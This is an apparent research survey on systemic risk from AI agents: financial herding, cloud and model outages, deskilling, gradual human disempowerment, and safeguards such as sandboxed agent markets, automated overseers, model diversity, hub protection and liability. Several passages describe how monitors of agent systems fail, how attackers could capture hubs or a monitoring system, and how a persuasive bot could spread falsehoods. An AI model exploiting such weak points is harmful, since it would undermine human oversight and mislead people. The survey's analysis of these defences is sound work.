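Kohli's agents never consider what other agents will do, which is often the most important question in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to study this question. They find that AI makes crises faster and more severe by worsening existing weaknesses in the financial system: heavy borrowing, shortages of cash and a lack of information about who is exposed to what. This happens partly through strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive when others take it too.

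Suppose a fund loses 5 percent by selling now. If it waits, it loses nothing as long as the others wait, but 20 percent if they all sell. It should sell once it puts the chance of a mass sale above 25 percent, because a quarter of 20 is 5. A thousand funds with different estimates won't all reach that threshold together, so some will stay in the market. If they all get the same estimate from the same data, they will all sell as soon as it passes 25 percent. Such a market might have fewer small sell-offs but more runs in which every fund sells.

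Borrowing makes even a modest fall in prices dangerous. An investor who has borrowed 90 percent of the price of their shares loses about 22 percent of their own money when prices fall by 2.16 percent, the tail liquidation in Kohli's simulation at the highest level of adoption. Lenders may then force a sale, and one failure can cause others through unpaid debts, as in models of default cascades between banks. Kohli's simulation leaves out these effects because its clients don't borrow.

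Faster crises also leave less time for a rescue. After the 1987 crash, the Federal Reserve had a night to prepare its statement and could telephone bankers one by one, but in the 2010 flash crash only an automatic safeguard could have acted in time. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how well authorities deal with AI. They want authorities to monitor its use, develop their own AI systems, connect them directly to financial firms' AI systems, and set up automatic crisis facilities. An automatic rescue would be fast enough, but private agents might learn to take bigger risks if they expect it.

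### Better markets on ordinary days

Automated traders also do a lot of good. Ross and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that language models help when they have sound information, because prices tracked true value better as AI agents replaced random traders. Kirilenko and colleagues show that faster but simpler programs also help. In the days before the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders and other intermediaries took part in about 45 percent of E-mini trading, which let people buy and sell without waiting for a matching customer. Even during the crash, arbitrageurs bought most of the contracts that long-term investors were selling, though they sold shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

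Part of the fast traders' profit probably came from slower ones. Fast traders normally accounted for 34 percent of purchases at the best available offer, but for 58 percent of the last 100 contracts before the price went up. Kohli cites a finding that language models' forecasts rely on recent returns about three times as strongly as people's do. Tripling this reliance in the simulation didn't increase tail liquidation, although it might seem likely to cause bubbles and panics.

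Good performance on ordinary days can make a crisis worse. The Presidential Task Force concluded that portfolio insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". Because moderate amounts had been easy to sell, the insurers adopted strategies that required selling far more than the market could absorb. Investors who see AI agents trade smoothly for years could make the same mistake.

### What supervisors say

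*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) raises the same worry about trust. It is a report from the scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. They expect AI to improve decisions and risk management, but they also expect its success in good times to lead people to trust it too much. Among the features of AI that could worsen a crisis, they rank difficulty in monitoring first, followed by dependence on a few providers, similar models and excessive trust. Speed is fifth, lower than Danielsson and Uthemann's work or the events of 2010 might suggest.

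Other authorities share the concern about concentration. The Canadian Securities Administrators warned in their 2025 report on systemic risk that heavy reliance on a few AI models could make markets more volatile and trading harder, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*. Kohli lists similar warnings from the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and two international bodies of regulators. These are judgements about what could happen, and none is based on a crisis caused by AI agents.

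Cecchetti and colleagues recommend stronger circuit breakers (automatic trading halts), new capital and liquidity requirements, changes to central banks' emergency lending, and more staff and computing power for supervisors. The 1988 task force had already called for halts coordinated across related markets. The Flash Crash illustrates the need for them, because the pause in futures trading did not stop absurd prices in individual shares.

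Supervisors may find it easier to act on agents' trading rules than on concentration. As Cecchetti and colleagues point out, the main AI developers are outside financial supervisors' authority. But supervisors do oversee many of the firms that manage people's savings, and could already ask them how many of their clients' agents would sell on the same day and what level of volatility would trigger the sales.

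## Can a society still recover once it depends on AI agents?

Prices recovered within half an hour of the Flash Crash because buyers were still around and could return. Recovery is harder when a shock removes something the system needs for it. If a mill burns down and half the town's bakers move away, rebuilding the mill won't reopen their bakeries. Scientists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's condition depends on its history as well as its present circumstances, so removing the cause of a decline may not restore the earlier state. People who hand their work to AI agents may lose the skills they would need if the agents failed, or the power to take the work back.

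### An outage that outlasted its cause

A cloud outage in October 2025 showed hysteresis on a scale of hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, and many of its services rely on a database called DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, when two copies of the program that maintains the database's internet addresses interfered with each other. A slow copy overwrote the newest list of addresses with an old one, and the other copy then deleted the old list as out of date. Programs trying to connect to the database in the Northern Virginia region could not find an address for it. The automatic system couldn't repair this, so engineers did it by hand, and customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m.

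The disruption went on until 2:20 p.m., nearly twelve hours after that repair. AWS's management software holds a short lease on each physical server and needs the database to renew it. Many leases had lapsed while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress even though the original fault was gone. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted some of the machines, then spent much of the day clearing further backlogs.

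During the AWS outage, servers that were already running kept working, but customers couldn't start new ones. Calls failed at call centres that used Amazon's software, and Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was crippled for hours. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then locked out legitimate customers.

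A company that relies on one AI model can fall back on a competitor's, but both can be down at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, with more errors later, and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis that also affected "compute partners", but nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause. Outages at one provider are common, as *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) points out, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

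Both incidents ended within a day, too soon for anyone to lose a skill. But Amazon's recovery depended on engineers who understood the system well enough to repair it without instructions. If agents did that work every day, fewer people might be able to step in.

### What happens to skills that people hand over

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before AI detection came into routine use and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

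The study didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so the doctors may simply have seen different kinds of patients in each. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The two groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per procedure didn't fall significantly.

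A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
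|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the first and last columns are small enough to be chance. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp at the end were 0.93 times the odds at the start, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's figure was 0.69, which is below that range, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths. AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, and they may have relied on it very little. The results for the less experienced doctors are less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance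 by doctors who had trained with AI, but it studied only six doctors.

Randomised experiments give clearer results, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many. Some of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded weak participants. In a second experiment, which tested everyone beforehand, the gap was smaller, at 71 percent compared with 77 percent, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

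The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main one, but the groups had scored about the same on the earlier test.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change this behaviour in a randomised experiment with 704 people. Some received feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving a problem in a later test without AI by about 50 percent. Giving people points for doing more of the work themselves had no clear effect.

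These sessions lasted minutes, and most participants were practising something rather than using an established skill. They show that people learn less when AI does the hard part, but not that an engineer with twenty years' experience will forget how to repair a server. Evidence on learning is also mixed. A meta-analysis of coding studies, which Maier and colleagues cite, found that AI raised productivity but had no significant effect on learning.

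Managers may find it hard to notice any loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three rounds, with AI available only in the second. In the last round, those who had used AI solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. AI may not have caused the gap, because people chose whether to use it. AI users' scores in the second round overstated how well they did alone afterwards, while other people's scores slightly understated it. A company that measures its staff only while they have AI could therefore overestimate how well they would cope without it.

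### A model in which dependence feeds itself

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, ask when gradual skill loss might become a collapse. In their model, H is people's capability and D is the share of their work that they delegate to AI. Both run from 0 to 1. Capability changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens only in the share of work that people still do, 1 − D, and is slow for people who know almost nothing. The small number ε lets them start again from zero. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. With the paper's baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people who always delegate a quarter of their work settle at a capability of about 0.8, and those who always delegate half settle at about 0.4. Those who always delegate more than roughly 62 percent end up at 0.1 or less.

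Delegation changes at the rate

γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD̄D(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, H, and when average delegation in the population, D̄, is higher. Delegating lowers H, which widens the gap between K and H and leads to even more delegation.

The loop produces hysteresis. Suppose an AI with a capability of 0.9 has reduced people's capability almost to zero, and an AI with a capability of 0.5 then replaces it. The new AI is still far better than they are, so they keep delegating, whereas a fully skilled population would hardly use it. For any K below 1, the equations allow both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the starting point.

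Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. Final average capability was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about K = 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. They name the effect after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

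Park and colleagues also simulated crises in which the AI was unavailable. With K = 0.9, people who never experienced a failure ended with a capability of 0.13, while those who lost the AI in a quarter of all steps ended with 0.35, because each failure forced them to practise. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI had a similar effect, raising final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but 0.31 is still less than half of the 0.8 that people started with. The simulation also leaves out the harm failures cause, such as missed payments or diagnoses, so it does not show whether real outages would do more good than harm.

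Most of the model's numbers are assumptions:

| Quantity | Value in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate, β | 0.03 | Within the range of 0.002 to 0.047 fitted to four sets of data |
| Learning rate, α | 0.05 | Assumed; a fit to school test scores gave 0.013 |
| Response to better AI, γ | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Social pressure, δ | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Ability to relearn from nothing, ε | 0.01 | Assumed |
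| Share of tasks AI can do | 0.7 | Assumed |
| Starting capability and delegation | 0.8 and 0.1 | Assumed |

Even the forgetting rates are rough estimates, each based on a single measured decline. One of the four comes from the disputed Polish colonoscopy result. Another treats the 38 percent of airline pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38 percent loss of skill. The rates are also per session, week or month, but a step in the simulation has no fixed length.

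The threshold of 0.85 is close to the starting capability of 0.8, possibly because the incentive to delegate appears once AI is better than people. Park and colleagues found thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied other assumptions. They call the threshold a hypothesis because the data support a decline in skill but not a sudden collapse. They fit the first equation closely to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. But many other things changed in those years, and the fit didn't test how delegation responds to better AI.

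The claim that recovery would take centuries is even weaker. According to the paper's supplement, people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 steps without AI to regain half of full capability, but another passage gives a longest recovery time of 78 steps. Solving the first equation gives about 92 steps. Capability takes about as long to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 when people delegate everything, so in this model people relearn about as fast as they forget. The main obstacle to recovery is that people with little skill have a strong incentive to keep delegating.

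People might also use the time they save to become better at something else. Park and colleagues modeled this with two skills and found a modest overall gain when AI could do only one of them. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed. The model leaves out any new skill that using AI itself might require.

### When institutions stop needing people

A society could keep its skills and still lose the power to change course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have leverage that nobody designed, because firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, that leverage weakens, even if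 every AI does exactly what its owner asks. A firm that keeps its human workers anyway may lose out to competitors that replace theirs.

In the United States, consumers account for around 70 percent of spending, and workers' pay has stayed near 60 percent of national income for over a century. Firms have reason to make what people want because people earn and spend most of the money. If pay shrank and AI-run businesses bought mostly from one another, firms would have less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in such an economy to states funded by oil. Those states can pay for an army and keep powerful supporters loyal without taxing the public, so they have less need to listen to it.

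Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence would be hard to reverse because economic and political changes interact. Suppose many people lose their jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. That solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, the AI companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If people later wanted their old jobs back, they would need political influence that they might have lost along with the jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this hysteresis in a society's institutions could become effectively permanent.

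One objection is that institutions keep each other in check, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that harm can spread through the same connections, and that all institutions face similar pressure to replace people with AI. They point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and culture. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also shows checks working, though slowly. Whether slow checks are good enough depends on how quickly AI replaces people.

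*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in these scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument does depend on AI that can replace people in nearly every role. If some important work still required people, those who did it would keep some leverage, and so would anyone who could strike with them.

Others expect people to adapt. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed 386 technology experts in 2026, about half expected people to be somewhat to very resilient to the changes AI brings, while 45 percent expected little or no resilience. One of the optimists, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, argued that people are remarkably able to cope and would rise to this challenge as they have to earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people other work to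 move into, whereas AI may compete for that work too.

The most practical objection is that people don't have to work to stay in control. They could own the AI companies, rely on the law to protect their property, and vote. Retired people are an encouraging precedent. They do little paid work, but in many democracies their savings and votes protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or government payments could keep people well off, but doubt that this would keep people in charge. Shareholders who can't follow what a company's agents are doing may collect dividends without directing anything, and elected politicians may depend on AI to draft laws and explain them.

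Retired people are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day and whom governments and firms still need. Many people own almost nothing, so they would have only their votes to protect them.

Norway is a better test of whether voting can survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one despite enormous oil revenues. This suggests that strong institutions can last if they are in place before the money arrives. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to staff its hospitals, courts and army. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this dependence on citizens.

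## Which changes to structure would make such systems more resilient?

Several researchers want to change how AI agents connect to people and to one another before much of society depends on the agents, much as Norway had strong institutions before it had oil. Each change mainly guards against one way that social systems could fail, and most haven't been tested outside models and small experiments.

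### Barriers around agent markets

A barrier between AI agents and the rest of the economy can limit contagion. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" in *Virtual Agent Economies* for linked markets where agents trade with one another. The more permeable a sandbox is, the more events inside it affect the outside, and vice versa. The researchers expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident, and a crash among agents could then spread to the rest of the economy.

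One proposal is to give agents their own currency. Suppose each of a town's forty bakeries gives its purchasing agent credits worth a week's flour, and the agent can spend nothing else. If the agents bid flour up to an absurd price overnight, no bakery loses more than a week's flour money. A person could approve each purchase of new credits.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The protection weakens as more activity moves into the sandbox. If the mill sells only through the agent market and that market fails, a bakery can keep its savings and still have no flour. The barrier could also cause a crisis if firms doubted the credits and all rushed to exchange them. Separation also prevents groups from helping each other. In the model of ten banks, two separate groups did better than one dense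 network against a large loss but worse against a small one.

The argument for barriers relies on such models and on an analogy with the Flash Crash. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend supervised pilot projects, for instance with a campus energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

### Slower and less synchronised agents

Delays give people time to stop contagion, and staggered timing limits the damage from common exposure. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents at all forty bakeries order a tenth of the flour they need. If they all order at midnight, the mill receives forty wrong orders at once. If each agent orders at a random moment within an hour and the mill raises the alarm after ten minutes, only about seven will have ordered by then. Staggering delays orders by half an hour on average, which hardly matters for flour but would matter a great deal for an ambulance.

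Most of the evidence comes from finance. A five-second pause in trading helped end the fall in futures prices in 2010, and slower trades and a cap on total trading reduced forced selling in Kohli's simulation. Tomašev and colleagues want similar safeguards for agent markets, in three layers. Automated overseers would watch for signs of fraud or instability, a second automated layer could freeze an account or hold a transaction, and people would review only the hardest cases.

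An overseer that holds suspicious transactions could do harm through false alarms. In a hypothetical market with a million transactions a day, ten of them harmful, an overseer that caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest would hold about 1,000 legitimate transactions a day. Fewer than one hold in a hundred would be justified. Each hold may leave someone else unable to pay, which could start a cascade. An overseer that runs on the same model as the agents may also miss the errors it shares with them. During the 1987 stock market crash, talk of a trading halt made some traders sell sooner.

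### Which diversity helps

Variety in models, data and rules can reduce the risk that many systems fail in the same way at once. *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (2018) imagines thousands of identical self-driving cars fleeing a wildfire in Los Angeles. They all choose the same open road, which leads into the flames. In a second version, one cheap, badly made car breaks down and blocks the road, so the cars behind it turn away sooner and hundreds of people survive. The essay proposes rules like those against monopolies to ensure a minimum number of independent systems in transport and similar uses, and accepts that this would lower efficiency. But the better outcome depends on luck, since the odd car could just as well have blocked the escape route. Hedden and Raghavan warn more generally against condemning algorithmic monoculture by a quick analogy with agriculture.

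Ecologists distinguish functional diversity, the range of things a group can do, from response diversity, how differently members doing the same job react to a disturbance. A backup requires response diversity. Five agents with different jobs may all stop if they rely on the same payment service and it fails.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* offers a way to find models that are less likely to fail together. The researchers took answers that 38 models gave to the same open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. Two answers with similar patterns compress better together than apart. To remove the effect of length and character frequencies, the researchers compared the result with shuffled versions of the same answers. Models whose answers shared less structure tended to have fewer joint failures on all ten sets of test questions,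 but the correlation was modest (−0.22 on average). Differences in what the answers meant predicted no further reduction once the researchers accounted for shared structure. When they used the measure to choose teams of five models, majority votes produced about a tenth fewer wrong answers than majority votes by equally capable teams.

Engineers have tried for decades to build software backups that fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the majority output wins, but human teams turned out to make mistakes on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44 percent of the gain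 that independent failures would have brought, and the share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

A chain of command can reduce the variety of ideas that an organisation gets from using different models. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups that mixed three models produced a wider range of ideas than groups that used a single model. Senior job titles didn't narrow the range when all the agents had equal standing, and it collapsed only when expertise came with authority over the others.

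Adding people to a group of AI agents may increase its variety more than adding a different model does. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which players tried to guess a hidden word, each starting from the previous player's best guess. Games that mixed people with Gemini agents scored 87.8 on average, compared with 72.8 for a mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.1 and 65.3 for Gemini alone. Gemini agents on their own kept trying words close to the hint, and only 37 percent of their guesses in a game were different words, compared with 58 percent in games with people. Groups of people without AI caught up with the mixed groups in the last rounds, so the main advantage of mixing was speed.

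### Protecting hubs

Because hubs are few, an operator can limit contagion by protecting a small number of members. In the earlier network of 100 members, where ten hubs have 22 connections each and the rest have 2, a fault persists if its spreading rate is above 0.077. If the operator protects ten random members, so that they can neither catch the fault nor pass it on, the threshold rises to about 0.085 by the same formula. Protecting the ten hubs instead raises it to about 0.69, because the other members then have, on average, less than one unprotected neighbour.

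Operators could give hubs backups, check the messages they forward and watch them for sudden changes in behaviour. This would also protect conventions, since attackers need far fewer committed agents if they can place them at hubs. But counting connections to find hubs can miss the most important parts of a system, such as Moltbook's instruction file. A monitoring system with access to every hub also becomes a hub itself, so an attacker who breaks into it gains control of the other hubs.

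### Bots that helped people work together

Well-placed artificial agents can also make a network work better. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) showed this with bots far simpler than today's AI agents. They put groups of 20 online players into networks with hubs. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could change at any time, but saw only their neighbours' colours. A group succeeded if it reached a state where no two neighbours had the same colour within five minutes, and its pay depended on how quickly it finished.

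Groups often got stuck with a clash remaining even though every player had already picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours. Someone then had to make an apparently bad move to free the others. The researchers therefore replaced three players with bots that chose a colour at random 0, 10 or 30 percent of the time and otherwise picked the one with the fewest clashes. They put the bots in the best-connected, the least-connected or random positions.

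Without bots, 20 of 30 groups finished, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots in the best-connected positions acted randomly 10 percent of the time, 17 of 20 groups finished, and the median fell to 103 seconds. Even players with no connection to a bot got stuck less. In the same positions, bots that never acted randomly prolonged the deadlocks, and those that acted randomly 30 percent of the time unsettled the whole network.

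None of the other eight combinations clearly beat people alone, so the evidence for the successful one is weaker than its p-value of 0.015 suggests. In nine independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 13 percent of the time. But an overall test also found differences between the conditions, and another 20 groups, whose players knew about the bots, did about as well. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) found that the benefit depends on how the agents use randomness and on the population, so 10 percent isn't a general rule.

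Bots can also help by changing who deals with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), groups of 16 people played 30 rounds of a game in which each could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. Some groups also had bots that offered people a chance to change their connections:

| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | At the end |
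|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A new connection to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A change to a random connection | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A chance to drop someone who hadn't cooperated | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperative players let freeloaders attach themselves to the generous ones, who then gave up. Generous players were able to cluster together when they had the chance to leave. A bot with the same power could do harm if it misjudged who was cheating, or if an attacker persuaded it to isolate an honest member.

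Experiments with language models show similar benefits but more ways for things to go wrong. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds with changing partners. Compared with people alone, final descriptions were 8 percent more alike when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23 percent less alike when they made up a third. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but the groups adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. Groups led by people used words such as "rabbit", while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares. When the agents used a weaker model, a one-third share did not cause the same drop in agreement. The participant numbers in the paper's tests suggest only one group of 24 for each share, so chance differences between groups could explain part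 of the pattern.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,265 people rated political statements that were either true or false. They then saw other participants' answers and, in some cases, a message from a bot that had the right answer and tailored its argument to them. On a five-point scale, people moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it. They also chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs. The researchers warn that a malicious bot of similar design could spread falsehoods.

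### Knowing whose agent it is

Identity checks help mainly against deliberate attacks, and they can also speed up recovery. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, proposes shared technical systems outside the agents, similar to the Internet's shared protocols. These systems would link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists some of the components, including incident reports and rollback (reversing an agent's actions).

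Signed credentials could help an agent judge a suspicious request. Tomašev and colleagues describe a scheme in which a marketplace signs a record of a seller's completed sales, the seller's agent stores it, and a buyer's agent checks the signature. The buyer has to trust the marketplace but not the seller. The fake accounts that vouched for the attacker in Microsoft's tests could not have forged a signature so easily. Proof that an account belongs to a unique person would make it harder for one operator to pose as a thousand people.

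Identifying agents does little to stop them from failing together, because forty honest, registered agents can still share a flaw. Recording each agent's underlying model would help more, because operators could then quickly find every agent with the flaw. Permanent identifiers also let others track what people buy and do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would, for example, show that a buyer has enough money without revealing the whole budget. But a thief who stole a marketplace's signing key could still issue excellent references for bad agents.

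Some agents will never register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing them by planting distinctive text where an agent will read it. The company providing the agent can then search for that text and identify the account. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide, and markers designed to survive paraphrasing still worked under attack. The method requires the company's cooperation, so it would probably fail against someone running a freely available model on their own computers.

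### People who can step in

Some failures will get past all these measures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways society can limit the damage once an AI capability has spread. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops that use from causing an initial harm, and remedy limits the harm that follows. If institutions are handing important decisions to AI, for example, avoidance could mean barring it from high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy. Defence could mean audits and human approval, and remedy could mean removing a harmful system from its role.

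Human fallback, meaning people who can take over when AI fails, helps whatever caused the failure. It resembles a hospital's backup generator, and Bernardi and colleagues also recommend drills for restarting a power grid or repairing digital systems. Staying ready costs money every day. If AI halves the time a task takes, a firm that still does a fifth of its tasks by hand needs 20 percent more working time than one that automates everything. In Park and colleagues' simulation, doing a fifth of tasks by hand preserved only part of people's skill. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that human approval can also give false reassurance, since people may start to approve what the AI suggests without checking it.

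Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives road safety as an encouraging precedent. Thanks to seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been killing people for decades by then, and AI is spreading much faster. Bernardi and colleagues' framework also doesn't show which responses work, and they make no claims about the merits of their examples. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measurable indicators of a society's capacity to cope.

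### Why firms choose fragile structures

A firm that uses the best model or the fastest agent keeps most of the benefit, while others bear most of the added risk. Suppose 100 firms can each gain 2 a year by switching to the most popular model. Each switch also adds 5 to the expected cost of a joint failure, which all the firms share equally. A firm that switches gains 2, and its share of the cost it adds is only 0.05, so every firm switches. Each firm then gains 2 but bears 100 × 0.05 = 5, a net loss of 3.

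*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for finance, where its model predicts too much investment in AI and too little in diversity. Speed creates the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues expect pressure for agents to negotiate ever faster on their users' behalf, and a firm that slowed only its own agents might lose deals. They also say that no single actor controls permeability, so a firm can't build the barrier around agent markets by itself.

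### Liability and insurance

Liability could make firms pay for harm to others. But Reed and colleagues argue that responsibility is split along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the user knows the task but may not know the weaknesses. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and give its suppliers duties that match their knowledge and control. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation.

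Neither idea settles who should pay when thousands of unconnected agents sell shares on the same day and each moves the price a little. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed a firm's assets. A firm worth $10 million has little financial reason to care whether its agents could do $20 million or $1 billion of damage, because it couldn't pay for either in full.

Insurance could cover larger losses, and charging more for dangerous arrangements could give firms a reason to reduce risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most agent risk now falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. They think explicit cover could be worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data, set standards and test agents' performance. Insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters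 Laboratories to deal with the dangers of electricity. Several authors work for insurers or a company that underwrites AI, so they have a commercial interest in this market.

Risks that many clients share are the hardest to insure. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, reserves of $20 million are enough in all but one or two years out of a thousand. If one faulty model causes all the losses, the insurer has no claims in most years and $1 billion in claims in about one year in a hundred. Claims average $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs fifty times the reserves in the second.

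Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude risks from this concentration that are currently uninsurable, such as the failure of a model provider. Ordinary insurance would then cover isolated accidents but not system-wide failures. For the largest losses, they suggest a fund owned jointly by model developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money in a disaster) and government backing. Government backing could encourage risk-taking, as any expected rescue can.

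### Rules for the whole system

Macroprudential rules are meant to protect a whole financial system, even when each firm looks safe on its own. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* proposes that regulators require variety in the training data, designs or retraining schedules of the models used by the most important financial institutions. Firms could also report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their other risk figures. Such rules would target firms' common exposure directly, and because they would apply to every competitor, no firm would lose business by complying alone.

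The paper acknowledges that measuring similarity could require access to companies' secrets. It also cites the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which warned that very detailed diversity rules could make firms more alike by leaving them fewer permitted algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan's doubts about the harms of monoculture are another reason for caution, at least outside finance. A regulator could avoid needing companies' secrets by comparing models' outputs, as the compression measure does. To avoid making firms more alike, it could limit how many firms' agents may sell at the same trigger and let each firm choose its own model and settings.

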